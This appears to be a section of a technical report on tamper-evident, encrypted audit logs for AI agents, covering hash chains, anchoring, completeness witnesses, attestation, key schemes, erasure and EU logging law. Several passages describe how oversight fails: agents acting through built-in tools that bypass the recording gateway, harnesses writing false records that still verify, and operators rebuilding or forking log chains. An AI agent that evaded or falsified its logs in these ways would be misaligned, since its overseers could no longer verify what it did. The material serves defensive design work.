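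*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further and puts the log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. A gateway on that machine approves or refuses each tool call and records the decision. This doesn't help if the agent can act without going through the gateway. When Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent products and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The log would have been intact but would not have included those actions.

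Storing the log separately does not protect it from the people who run the store. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store, and Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full control of the database could replace the whole log. Detecting such changes requires both cryptography and someone outside the operator's control.

### Numbering and chaining the entries

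The simplest protection is to number the entries, so that a missing entry leaves a gap, as in 1, 2, 4. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, keeps a separate count for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a gap also shows what kind of action is missing. Numbering cannot reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, and anyone who can edit the log can renumber the entries.

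A hash chain makes editing harder to hide. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers its number, its content and that earlier hash. Here is a chain for part of the `tidy.py` run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
no.  content                    previous  own hash
1    write tidy.py              0000      a41c
2    run python3 tidy.py        a41c      7be0
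3    run pytest                 7be0      c95d
4    tell user: tests pass      c95d      18f2
```

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to `run python3 --version`. An auditor who recalculates its hash now gets `e36a`, but entry 3 still contains `7be0`, so the auditor knows that something before entry 3 has changed. To hide the edit, the culprit has to rebuild the rest of the chain:

```
2    run python3 --version      a41c      e36a
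3    run pytest                 e36a      09b7
4    tell user: tests pass      09b7      5d07
```

Every link in the new chain is valid. Rebuilding the chain takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret. The only sign of the edit is that the last hash is `5d07` instead of `18f2`, and only someone who kept the original value can notice the change.

The recorder and the auditor must also turn each entry into the same bytes before hashing it. In JSON, a common text format for data, `{"exit": 0}` and `{"exit":0}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. Without fixed rules for spacing, field order and number formatting, an unaltered log could look altered. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this problem by using a binary format that permits only one encoding of each entry.

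### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check a single entry in a chain, an auditor needs the entries or hashes that connect it to a trusted value. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs far fewer. The recorder hashes each entry in a batch, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the batch.

The Flight Recorder uses batches of 100. When a level has an odd number of hashes, it duplicates the last one, so the levels contain 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 hashes. To prove that entry 14 belongs to the batch, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level below the root:

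| Step | Hash supplied | Result after hashing covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 13 | Entries 13–14 |
| 2 | Entries 15–16 | Entries 13–16 |
| 3 | Entries 9–12 | Entries 9–16 |
| 4 | Entries 1–8 | Entries 1–16 |
| 5 | Entries 17–32 | Entries 1–32 |
| 6 | Entries 33–64 | Entries 1–64 |
| 7 | Entries 65–100 | The whole batch |

The auditor starts with the hash of entry 14 and combines it with each supplied hash in turn. If the final result matches the root, entry 14 was in the batch in exactly that form. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the seven total 224 bytes, compared with 3,168 bytes for the hashes of the other 99 entries. Doubling the batch size adds only one hash to the proof. The auditor also cannot read the other entries from these hashes.

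The recorder then links the batches to one another. If *M* is the Merkle root of batch *t* and *H* is the hash function, the value it publishes is

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

where ‖ means placing the two values end to end. Because each published value depends on the one before it, an operator who deletes an entire batch leaves a break in the sequence.

### Signing and anchoring

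A hash chain doesn't identify who wrote it. If the recorder also signs each entry or batch with a secret key, an intruder without that key can't produce a convincing replacement. Nian and colleagues rank logs from 0 to 3, with 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only storage, 2 for hash chaining and 3 for signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

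Whoever controls the signing key can rewrite even a log at the top of this scale. In *NovaFabric*, which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) states that a person with the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes keeping the key in a separate service that never releases it. An intruder then can't copy the key, but might still be able to request signatures while controlling the recorder.

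Anchoring makes tampering by the key holder detectable. It means storing a hash of the log, such as `18f2` or a batch's published value, with a party or on a medium where the log's operator cannot change it. If the operator later rebuilds and re-signs the log, the new hash won't match the anchored one.

Brömme points out that an anchor shows that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It doesn't show exactly when the event happened, or that the recorder captured it honestly. The order of anchors on a blockchain is also an unreliable guide to the order of events, because fees and network delays can affect which transaction goes through first. The order has to come from the sequence numbers in the log.

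### How well the layers detected tampering

The Flight Recorder's layers were tested on an artificial log of 10,000 entries. Some attacks edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. Others were forks, in which an operator starts from a shared history and writes two different continuations, perhaps to show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. The table gives the share of attacks detected as each layer was added.

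| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. Without a hash chain, the verifier detected nothing.

The 90% figure means that the chain worked at nine of the ten positions and failed at the last entry, which has no successor to store its hash. In a real log the same weakness would affect one entry in 10,000, although the newest entry may well be the one an intruder most wants to change. Batching fixed this because the recorder had already saved the hashes of all the entries in the final batch. Every entry in the test log was in a finished batch because the log was a whole number of batches long, but the newest entries in a log still in use usually aren't in a finished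 batch.

The fork results matter more for disputes. Both branches of a fork have valid links, so an auditor with only one branch finds nothing wrong. The rebuilt `tidy.py` chain is such a fork, and neither chaining nor batching would expose it without the old hash. The researchers detected the forks by comparing the second branch with values they had anchored from the first.

These checks test whether the design works as intended, but they give little idea of how it would fare against a determined attacker. The designers chose the attacks themselves and ran the test once.

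### What the protection costs

With every layer switched on, the Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper describes the Flight Recorder's figures as additions to those of a plain log, but its results show that they are totals. The extra time would not be noticeable, because a tool call often takes a second or more. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and preparing its anchor, work that an operator could run in the background.

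Most of this evidence comes from synthetic workloads. The researchers also replayed five real coding runs, but these contained only 38 entries. Shah and Kathrotia report similar overhead for a different hash-chained system, also under test conditions. Its median delays were 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, and its average record was 524 bytes.

The cost of anchoring depends on how often the operator does it. The Flight Recorder anchors to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Its designers compared costs on Ethereum's main chain and on a "layer 2" network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on the main chain. The figures below are for 100,000 entries at one per second.

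| Entries per batch | Time between anchors | Main chain | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and then assumed prices for it, so actual bills would vary. Real agents also work in bursts. An agent that made three calls and then waited for its user could leave those calls unanchored for hours, so it would be sensible to close batches after a set time as well as a set number of entries. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact actions immediately and leaving routine ones for the next batch.

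### Choosing whom to trust with the anchor

| Where the hash goes | Whom a verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the storage | This is often the operator |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | The operator can timestamp two versions and reveal one |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless users compare what they see | Different users may see different versions |
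| Outside witness | The witness | It could collude with the operator or lose its copy |
| Public blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history | The operator can delay an anchor |

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing a file for a set period. The Flight Recorder's designers consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits. The storage is less convincing to outsiders when the company chose it and manages the account.

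A timestamping authority receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs the result, without seeing the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric combines such a timestamp with a signature and a Merkle-based log, without using a blockchain. In tests, its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list, which browsers already rely on to expose fraudulent website certificates. *Fortress* (2026) explains that users depend on the list's server to work and stay available but don't have to trust it for security. If the server shows users different versions of the list, they can detect this by comparing what they received, either through a shared bulletin board or by exchanging messages. Ordinary users seldom do this, so *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) assigns the comparison to independent witnesses, and its protocol can prevent the server from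 showing different versions instead of only detecting them later.

The Flight Recorder's designers argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain doesn't require two disputing companies to have agreed in advance on whom to trust. This is an advantage, but a verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, which the operator must publish beforehand. Many layer-2 networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions, although users can bypass that operator by going to the main chain. The designers did not test any of the alternatives against their own system.

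Most operators probably don't need a blockchain. If a company sells an agent to a known customer, the customer can act as the witness or choose one. The case for a blockchain is stronger when agents from many companies deal with each other and nobody can predict which of them will end up in a dispute.

None of these options preserves the log itself. If the operator loses entry 14, the anchored hash shows that a batch existed but cannot restore the record of what the agent did.

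### Integrity and completeness

A hash chain held by the operator offers integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not completeness, meaning that the log contains everything it should. The documentation for *halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan that adds a hash-chained log to an agent, explains this limit. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* gives the example of a vendor that deletes a Tuesday's embarrassing entries from its log and rebuilds the chain, so that the remaining entries are fully consistent with each other.

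*halo-record* can periodically send the number of entries and the latest hash to an outside witness. Suppose that on Tuesday night the witness stores "5,300 entries" and `18f2`. If the vendor then deletes Tuesday's entries and rebuilds the chain, entry 5,300 will be missing or will have a different hash. The witness never sees what the entries contain. It has to be independent, because a witness run by the vendor would prove nothing to a customer. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, but anyone can run one. He told Help Net Security that most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

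The witness can show that nobody removed entries after its last visit, but it can't detect an entry the vendor deleted before the visit or an action the recorder never wrote down. The package's documentation calls the result of this check a completeness verdict, which overstates what the check can show.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that chaining, signing and anchoring a log cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose a company claims that its agent sends only approved emails. In one possible month, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both approved. In another, it also sends *c* without approval and leaves *c* out of the log. The log, its signatures and its anchors are the same in both months. An auditor who has only those must reach the same verdict either way, and confirming the claim would be wrong in the second month, so the only safe verdict is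 that the claim is undecidable.

An auditor can find missing entries by comparing the agent's log with a second record that the agent and its team don't write. In a constructed example from Zhao, a signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The auditor learns of the fourth email but may not know whether the agent sent it, since a person may have used the same account. One email shown to lack approval is enough to disprove the company's claim that every email was approved, but confirming the claim requires a record of every email that left the company.

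In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same point with aider, a real coding agent. They gave its harness a hash chain, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Comparing the harness's record with a separate ledger, in both directions, exposed the false records in all 28.

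That ledger recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. It was also hash-chained, and a public service timestamped the latest entry. The important difference was that the harness could not write to it. In 84 later runs, the researchers also blocked every network route except the one through their recorder, so the harness could not contact the model without being recorded. They checked the ledger against the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. A provider's records can therefore help detect an operator who rewrites the ledger, if the provider keeps them and agrees to hand them over.

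Records can also be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, run as released, lost tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

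The service the agent contacts can also provide a second record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each action, which the agent's owner can later look up in a log. The owner can verify every receipt the log returns but can't tell whether its operator withheld others. If each receipt went to several independent logs, their operators would all have to collude to hide it. Even then, the logs would not show an action if the service issued no receipt for it.

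Anyone handing over a log should state the period it covers and whether it is complete for that period. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* recommends that software report an export as incomplete if it can't determine whether the export is complete. This is sensible because an auditor who sees a valid signature may otherwise assume that nothing is missing. The share of actions that reach the log should be measured by testing before an incident.

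### Entries written after a takeover

An intruder who controls the recorder can write false entries that are correctly numbered, chained, signed and anchored. For example, if the recorder anchors a batch at 14:08:20 and an intruder takes over the machine at 14:10:00, the intruder can write false entries from 14:10:00 onward, and later anchors will cover them. The Flight Recorder accepts this limit, which it takes from a 1999 paper on encrypted logs by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey.

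- **Before 14:08:20:** the anchor will expose any later change.
- **From 14:08:20 to 14:10:00:** the entries were honest when the recorder wrote them, but the intruder can rewrite them before the next anchor.
- **After 14:10:00:** the intruder can invent entries or stop recording real ones.

More frequent anchoring shortens the middle period. Copying each entry to another machine as soon as the recorder writes it would nearly eliminate that period, provided the intruder can't reach the copy. Neither measure helps with entries written after 14:10:00. Investigators often don't know when the takeover happened, so they may have to distrust entries from well before they first noticed a problem.

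Remote attestation might reduce how much a verifier has to take on trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how it works. Some processors can run software in an isolated area that even the operating system cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software loaded there and uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a report containing the hash. The verifier can then compare this hash with that of a published version of the recorder.

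*Airlock* (2026), a system for confining agents, uses this method for its log. The recorder runs inside a protected virtual machine and sends its chained entries to a remote ledger. The first entry is the attestation report, tied to the recorder's signing key and to that boot of the machine, and every later entry identifies the same boot. An auditor can therefore check which software held the key when the chain began. If an intruder later breaks into the virtual machine, the entries already in the remote ledger survive.

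The Flight Recorder's designers suggest also attesting the gateway that handles tool calls, but they haven't built this. Currently, a verifier has to trust that the operator didn't switch off the recording. With attestation, the verifier could check that the gateway started with the published code, which would make it harder to bypass the recorder undetected.

Attestation identifies the software that started, but an intruder may later exploit a flaw in that software. It depends on the processor's manufacturer and on the secrecy of the attestation key. The verifier must also check that the report is new, because an attacker could otherwise reuse a report from before the takeover. Verifiers usually check this by sending a random number that the report must include. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in this kind of check in open-source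 verification software.

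## Encrypting the records, controlling who reads them and deciding how long to keep them

Hashes, signatures and anchors can show that nobody has altered a log, but they don't stop anyone from reading it. The details an investigator needs most are often the ones an operator most wants to keep private. Suppose a customer-support agent runs two commands:

```
mysql -u support -pTulip88 shop -e "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 4417"
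cat pricing/2027-draft.csv
```

The first command contains a database password, and its output contains a customer's name and address. The second prints next year's prices, which would be useful to a competitor. Someone investigating a leak needs to know exactly what the agent asked for and what came back. But a log that keeps all of this will contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets from every system the agent can reach, and an intruder who steals the log gets them all.

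### Redaction, hashing and encryption

Operators have three ways to reduce this risk.

| Method | What an investigator can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Only the text that the harness left in | Nobody can undo it |
| Hashing | Whether a suspected text matches the original | An outsider can test guesses too |
| Encryption | The full text, with the key | Whoever gets the key can read it, and losing the key loses the evidence |

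Redaction means removing sensitive text before writing the log entry. Redaction software usually looks for patterns, such as the standard format of a cloud provider's access keys. It would miss the password in `mysql -pTulip88` unless it also had a rule for passwords that come straight after `-p` in a `mysql` command. It can also delete a file name that resembles a key, which an investigator then can't recover.

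For passwords, it is better to keep the secret out of the command. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway includes a credential broker that does this. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after authorising the call. The agent's request therefore contains a placeholder, which is safe to log. The broker works only for calls that the gateway forwards, and it does not hide secrets in the output, such as when an agent prints a settings file.

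Investigators need to know which password the agent exposed, so that someone can change it, but they seldom need the password itself. With customer records and internal documents, the content may be the whole subject of the investigation. Of the three methods, only encryption keeps that content available without exposing it to everyone who can read the log.

### Why a hash of a guessable value hides little

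Nobody can compute the original text from its hash, but an attacker can guess the text, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. Suppose a log contains the hash of a four-digit door code. There are only 10,000 possible codes, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second. A date of birth within the past century has about 36,500 possibilities, and an approver's "yes" or "no" has two.

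Many shell commands are also easy to guess. If a log stores only a hash of each call's arguments, as in Sharif's draft format, an outsider with a copy of the log can check it for `python3 tidy.py` as easily as an investigator can.

One fix is to mix a secret key into the hash, so that an attacker without the key can't hash guesses and compare them with the log. The same input still produces the same hash, so an investigator can see that two entries involve the same customer without learning who it is, but so can anyone else who reads the log. An auditor who receives the key to check one entry can also test guesses against every other entry hashed with it.

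The other fix is to add a long random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it, so that an attacker has to guess the salt as well as the code. The harness has to keep the salt secret, because an attacker who can see it needs at most 10,000 guesses to find the door code. Websites can store salts openly beside their users' password hashes because they use them to stop an attacker from using one precomputed table against many accounts. The simplest way for the harness to hide the salt is to put it inside the encrypted payload. An auditor who decrypts that payload can then check that entry and no others.

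*Agent Flight Recorder* puts an unsalted hash of each payload's plaintext in the readable part of the log. A payload usually contains enough detail, such as approval times, to make guessing difficult, but an insider who knows the format and most of the details could still test guesses about a short, routine call against the hash.

### Readable metadata and encrypted payloads

An auditor needs some information in readable form to find the right entries. Each readable record in the Flight Recorder's design contains an identifier, a sequence number, the tool's name, the time, the recorder's identity and the hashes that link the log together. The command, the approver's name and the output are in the encrypted payload. With only the readable records, an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the log, count the shell calls and see when they happened.

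This split makes the log harder to search. The Flight Recorder's near-perfect search results came from queries on fields such as the policy rule and the environment, which are part of the payload. If the payload is encrypted, an investigator has to decrypt many entries before running the same queries. None of the evaluated configurations used encryption, so the search results and the figure of 48 microseconds per entry don't account for it. The delay from encryption is probably not a concern, since Kodathala reports that a decision in aiAuthZ, including two encrypted database writes, took at most 30 microseconds.

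The simplest way to keep an encrypted log partly searchable is to leave a few low-risk fields unencrypted, such as the name of the policy rule and its verdict. Cryptographers have also proposed ways to search text that stays encrypted. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) describes a scheme in which the log's owner can let an investigator search part of the log without revealing anything about the rest.

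Readable fields can also reveal more than their designers intended. Kodathala encrypts the arguments and results of tool calls but records a readable reason for each decision, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, which includes a path from the arguments. If the agent had asked for `/home/jsmith/divorce/settlement.pdf`, the reason could reveal a private matter even though the payload was encrypted. Tool names can do the same. The name `book_oncology_appointment`, together with a user and a time, reveals most of what the encrypted payload contains.

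Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, separate the two kinds of information more widely. The audit trail contains hashes and redacted summaries, and points to fuller logs with stricter access controls. If several companies are involved, one can publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version. Another company's auditor can then link the two records without seeing the content. The prototype does not try to provide confidentiality, so anyone using it for sensitive records would have to add encryption and access controls.

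### Keys that change with every entry

Encryption is little help if an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log and finds the key there. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) describe a method that needs little computation and keeps entries written before the takeover unreadable to the intruder. They set out the steps in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

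The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret, A<sub>0</sub>. For each entry *j*, the logging machine does the following, where *H* is a hash function and W<sub>j</sub> is a label for the type of entry:

1. It computes an encryption key, K<sub>j</sub> = H(W<sub>j</sub>, A<sub>j</sub>), and encrypts the entry with it.
2. It adds the encrypted text and the label to a hash chain.
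3. It uses A<sub>j</sub> to compute a tag on the latest value in the chain. Only someone who has A<sub>j</sub> can produce this tag.
4. It computes the next secret, A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>), and permanently deletes A<sub>j</sub> and K<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it finishes entry 500, when it holds A<sub>501</sub>. The intruder can compute every later secret by hashing, but can't reverse the hash to get A<sub>500</sub>. The first 500 entries therefore can't be read or convincingly rewritten. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect this when the two machines next communicate. The trusted machine kept A<sub>0</sub>, so it can recompute all the keys and read the whole log.

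The label in the first step controls who can read which entries. Say a compliance officer may read entries labelled "policy" but not those labelled "output". The officer sends the trusted machine a list of the wanted entries and their labels, and receives one key for each entry that the rules allow. If the officer asks for an "output" entry and calls it "policy", the trusted machine computes a key from the wrong label, and that key doesn't decrypt the entry. The trusted machine can therefore enforce the rule without having its own copy of the log. The officer can't use the keys to forge anything, because nobody can compute A<sub>j</sub> from K<sub>j</sub>.

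A harness could use these labels by splitting each tool call into several entries, such as the policy decision, the command and the output. A reviewer could then check, without seeing the customers' bank details, whether someone had approved each payment.

Schneier and Kelsey compute their hash chain over the encrypted text, not the original. Anyone can therefore verify the chain without a key, and outsiders can't use it to test guesses about the original text because it contains no hash of that text.

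The scheme depends on the machine deleting its old secrets. Some agent platforms save a copy of the machine's memory so that they can resume after a crash. If that copy contains an old secret, an intruder could use it to compute all the later ones. The trusted machine is also an obvious target because whoever controls it can read everything.

Many agents may not need the scheme. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection can simply encrypt each entry and send it to the trusted machine at once. Most agents that run on a company's servers have such a connection. Changing keys are more useful for an agent on a laptop that is often offline.

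### The Flight Recorder's three levels of keys

*Agent Flight Recorder* uses keys mainly to let an operator show an auditor some entries and not others. It starts with one master secret. From this secret and a batch's identifier, it computes a key for the batch, which the paper calls an epoch key. From the epoch key and an entry's identifier, it computes a key for that entry:

K<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(master, epoch_id<sub>t</sub>)

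k<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>t</sub>, event_id<sub>i</sub>)

HKDF is a standard function for turning one secret into many keys. Like a hash, it works in only one direction, so an auditor who has an entry's key can't compute the epoch key or the key to any other entry.

Here is how an audit of 3 entries out of 1,000 would work, with batches of 100. Suppose a customer complains that an agent changed an order without permission. From the tool names and times in the readable records, the auditor picks out entries 14, 230 and 871. They are in the first, third and ninth batches. The operator supplies three entry keys, the three encrypted payloads and a Merkle proof for each entry. For each one, the auditor then:

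1. decrypts the payload with the entry's key
2. hashes the result and compares it with the payload hash in the readable record, which would expose a substituted payload
3. checks the record's Merkle proof against the batch's published value.

The other 997 payloads stay closed. The auditor can still check that their records are genuine, because that check doesn't require the content.

| What the operator hands over | Payloads the auditor can read |
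|---|---|
| Three entry keys | 3 |
| Three epoch keys | 300 |
| The master secret | 1,000 |

Anyone with an epoch key can decrypt its whole batch, because computing an entry's key requires only the epoch key and the entry's identifier, which is in the readable records. An operator who sends an epoch key for convenience therefore discloses all 100 payloads in the batch, as would an operator ordered by a court to hand over the key. The designers acknowledge this and say that the scheme provides selective disclosure only when the audit is cooperative. They suggest that later versions could use zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that an entry meets a rule without revealing the entry.

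Three entries may also be too few. If entry 230 shows that the agent cancelled the order, the reason might be in a web page it read at entry 212. The auditor would then have to ask for that entry, and perhaps for several more. The operator may object to each request, so the two sides should agree in advance who decides. A single entry can also reveal too much. If the agent printed a table of 5,000 customers to find one, the key to that entry reveals all 5,000. A recorder could reduce this problem by encrypting the output separately from the command.

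The Flight Recorder's keys give less protection against an intruder than Schneier and Kelsey's, because the master secret never changes. Anyone who finds it on the recorder's machine can read every payload ever written. The recorder's threat model does not include reading the log. An operator could limit the damage by keeping the master secret on a separate machine that issues one epoch key at a time. If the recorder deleted each key when it closed the batch, an intruder would find only the key to the current 100 entries.

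### Who may read the log

Even the best key scheme doesn't protect records if the wrong people have the keys. Most of the rules an operator needs are already used for other kinds of sensitive records, but few designers have applied them to agents.

| Rule | Established practice | Use in agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the keys | Keeping keys on a separate, protected system | Built by Kodathala |
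| The people who run the agent cannot decrypt its log alone | Dividing sensitive duties between staff | A recommendation |
| Two people must agree to release a key | Common for valuable keys in banking | A recommendation, based on an option in Schneier and Kelsey |
| The system records every release | Common for medical records | Proposed by Ojewale and colleagues |
| One person can get access in an emergency | Common in hospitals | A recommendation |

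Kodathala keeps the master key on the gateway, out of the agent's reach. This protects the payloads from the agent but not from the gateway's administrators, who issue access tokens, set policy and export audit records. If an investigation concerns how those administrators set up the agent, they shouldn't decide which entries to open. A security or legal team that doesn't run the agent would be a better choice.

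An operator can set up two-person release with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest storing A<sub>0</sub> this way across *n* machines, any *m* of which could recover it. With three pieces and a threshold of two, a company could give one each to its head of security, its lawyer and an outside trustee. None of them could read the log alone, and the evidence would survive the loss of one piece. Schneier and Kelsey warn that such distributed schemes seem to work better for proving that entries are genuine than for keeping them secret.

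Another drawback of splitting the master secret is that the people who rebuild it can then read everything. It is safer if they approve a request together and a separate service computes and releases the entry keys. Nobody then handles the master secret, and the approval covers only the requested entries.

The record of each release should state who was given access, to which entries and why, and that person should not be able to edit it. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding each export to the audit trail as a separate event, which creates a second record of who inspected which evidence. Logging access this way works well if people can read payloads only through a controlled viewer. If they receive keys, the system can record the release but not later use, because someone with a key and a copy of the payload can read it again or pass it on.

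Emergency access matters because agents work quickly. If an agent starts deleting customer records at 3 a.m. while the second approver is asleep, the engineer on duty needs to see what it is doing. A sensible rule would let that engineer open the current session's log without a second approval, alert the other key holders immediately and require a review the next day. The engineer doesn't need last year's log to stop the deletions, so the emergency key shouldn't open it.

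### Erasing payloads without breaking the chain

Operators also have to delete things, because a retention period has ended or because someone has asked them to erase personal data. Deleting an entry from a hash chain leaves a break that looks like tampering. Kodathala avoids this in aiAuthZ by leaving the encrypted payload out of the calculation. Each row's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content. When the gateway erases a payload, it empties the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and adds the erasure to the chain as a new event. With invented values, the result might look like this:

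```
BEFORE
row 57    lookup_order  allow   content hash 6c1f...   payload: encrypted
          row hash 90ad...

AFTER
row 57    lookup_order  allow   content hash 6c1f...   payload: erased
          row hash 90ad...
row 903   redaction of row 57
          row hash 2be7...
```

An auditor who recalculates the hash of row 57 still gets `90ad...`, because the hash's inputs haven't changed. The whole chain verifies, and row 903 records when the erasure happened.

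Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that normally means destroying the key to encrypted data. aiAuthZ instead deletes the encrypted data and keeps the key, because it encrypts every payload with one master key and destroying that key would erase the entire log. If the company has a backup of the database from last month, the gateway can still decrypt the payload of row 57 from it. Destroying a key makes every copy of the data unreadable, including forgotten ones, as long as nobody has kept a copy of the key.

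The Flight Recorder paper notes a related difficulty in its own scheme. Deleting an entry's key achieves nothing if the epoch key still exists, because anyone who holds the epoch key can recompute the entry's key. The paper says the operator must destroy the epoch key or re-encrypt it. But the epoch key can itself be recomputed from the master secret, so erasing a single payload would mean moving the rest of the log to a new master secret and destroying the old one.

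It would be easier to give each entry its own random key and store the keys in a separate table. To erase an entry, the operator would delete its key from the table and any backups. At 10,000 entries a day and 32 bytes a key, the table would grow by about 320 kilobytes a day. An operator who receives many erasure requests could instead use one key per customer, although this gets complicated when an entry concerns several customers.

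Erasure also leaves information behind. Row 57 still shows which tool ran and when, and possibly a reason containing part of the arguments. If the content was short and the gateway didn't add a secret salt, someone could still recover it by checking guesses against the content hash. An auditor who decrypted the payload earlier, or the model provider, may also have a copy. Kodathala concludes that erasing personal data and keeping an unbroken history "therefore coexist". The Flight Recorder paper is more cautious, and its view is safer to plan around. It says that whether erasure satisfies data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person.

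An operator could also use erasure to destroy embarrassing evidence. The redaction event would show an investigator that a payload was erased and when, but not what it contained. Operators should therefore pause routine deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, and record who paused it.

### What the law requires

Of the laws and standards discussed here, the EU's AI Act has the most specific logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applications could be high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not be.

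The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the text as it stood before amendments in 2026, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor how it operates. Only certain biometric identification systems have a detailed minimum list of what to record, which includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention commands, outputs or reasons, and it doesn't require hash chains or encryption. A company could log every action its agent takes and still have to argue about whether it had recorded the relevant events.

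Article 19 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems, according to the non-profit appliedAI Institute.

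These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable a few days before that deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on July 27 and postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

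- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics
- August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask organisations to erase their data in certain circumstances. There are exceptions, such as when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

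A company can't use the six-month rule to justify keeping every payload. Under Article 19, the minimum applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The company would have to explain why it needs the content of each kind of entry, which is easier for a command that changed a customer's account than for a directory listing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced nothing as specific. Ojewale and colleagues cite its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as calling for records that support oversight and investigation. NIST's draft paper on agent identity is only a request for comments, so it doesn't create a duty to log anything.

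### Setting retention periods

An operator can keep metadata and payloads for different periods because they carry different risks. There is good reason to keep the readable metadata records longest, since they are small and let an auditor verify the chain years later. The payloads of calls that changed something should probably be kept for at least six months, whether or not the AI Act applies, because an intrusion may be reported long after it happens. In the Services Australia case, the agency received notice 84 days after the intrusion.

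The retention period for read-only calls is harder to choose. These calls make up most of many agents' work and often contain the most personal data, which is a reason to delete them soon. But they also record what the agent read before it acted, and a hidden instruction on a web page would appear only in them. One compromise is to keep the payload of a read-only call as long as that of any later call in the same session that changed something, and to delete other read-only payloads sooner.

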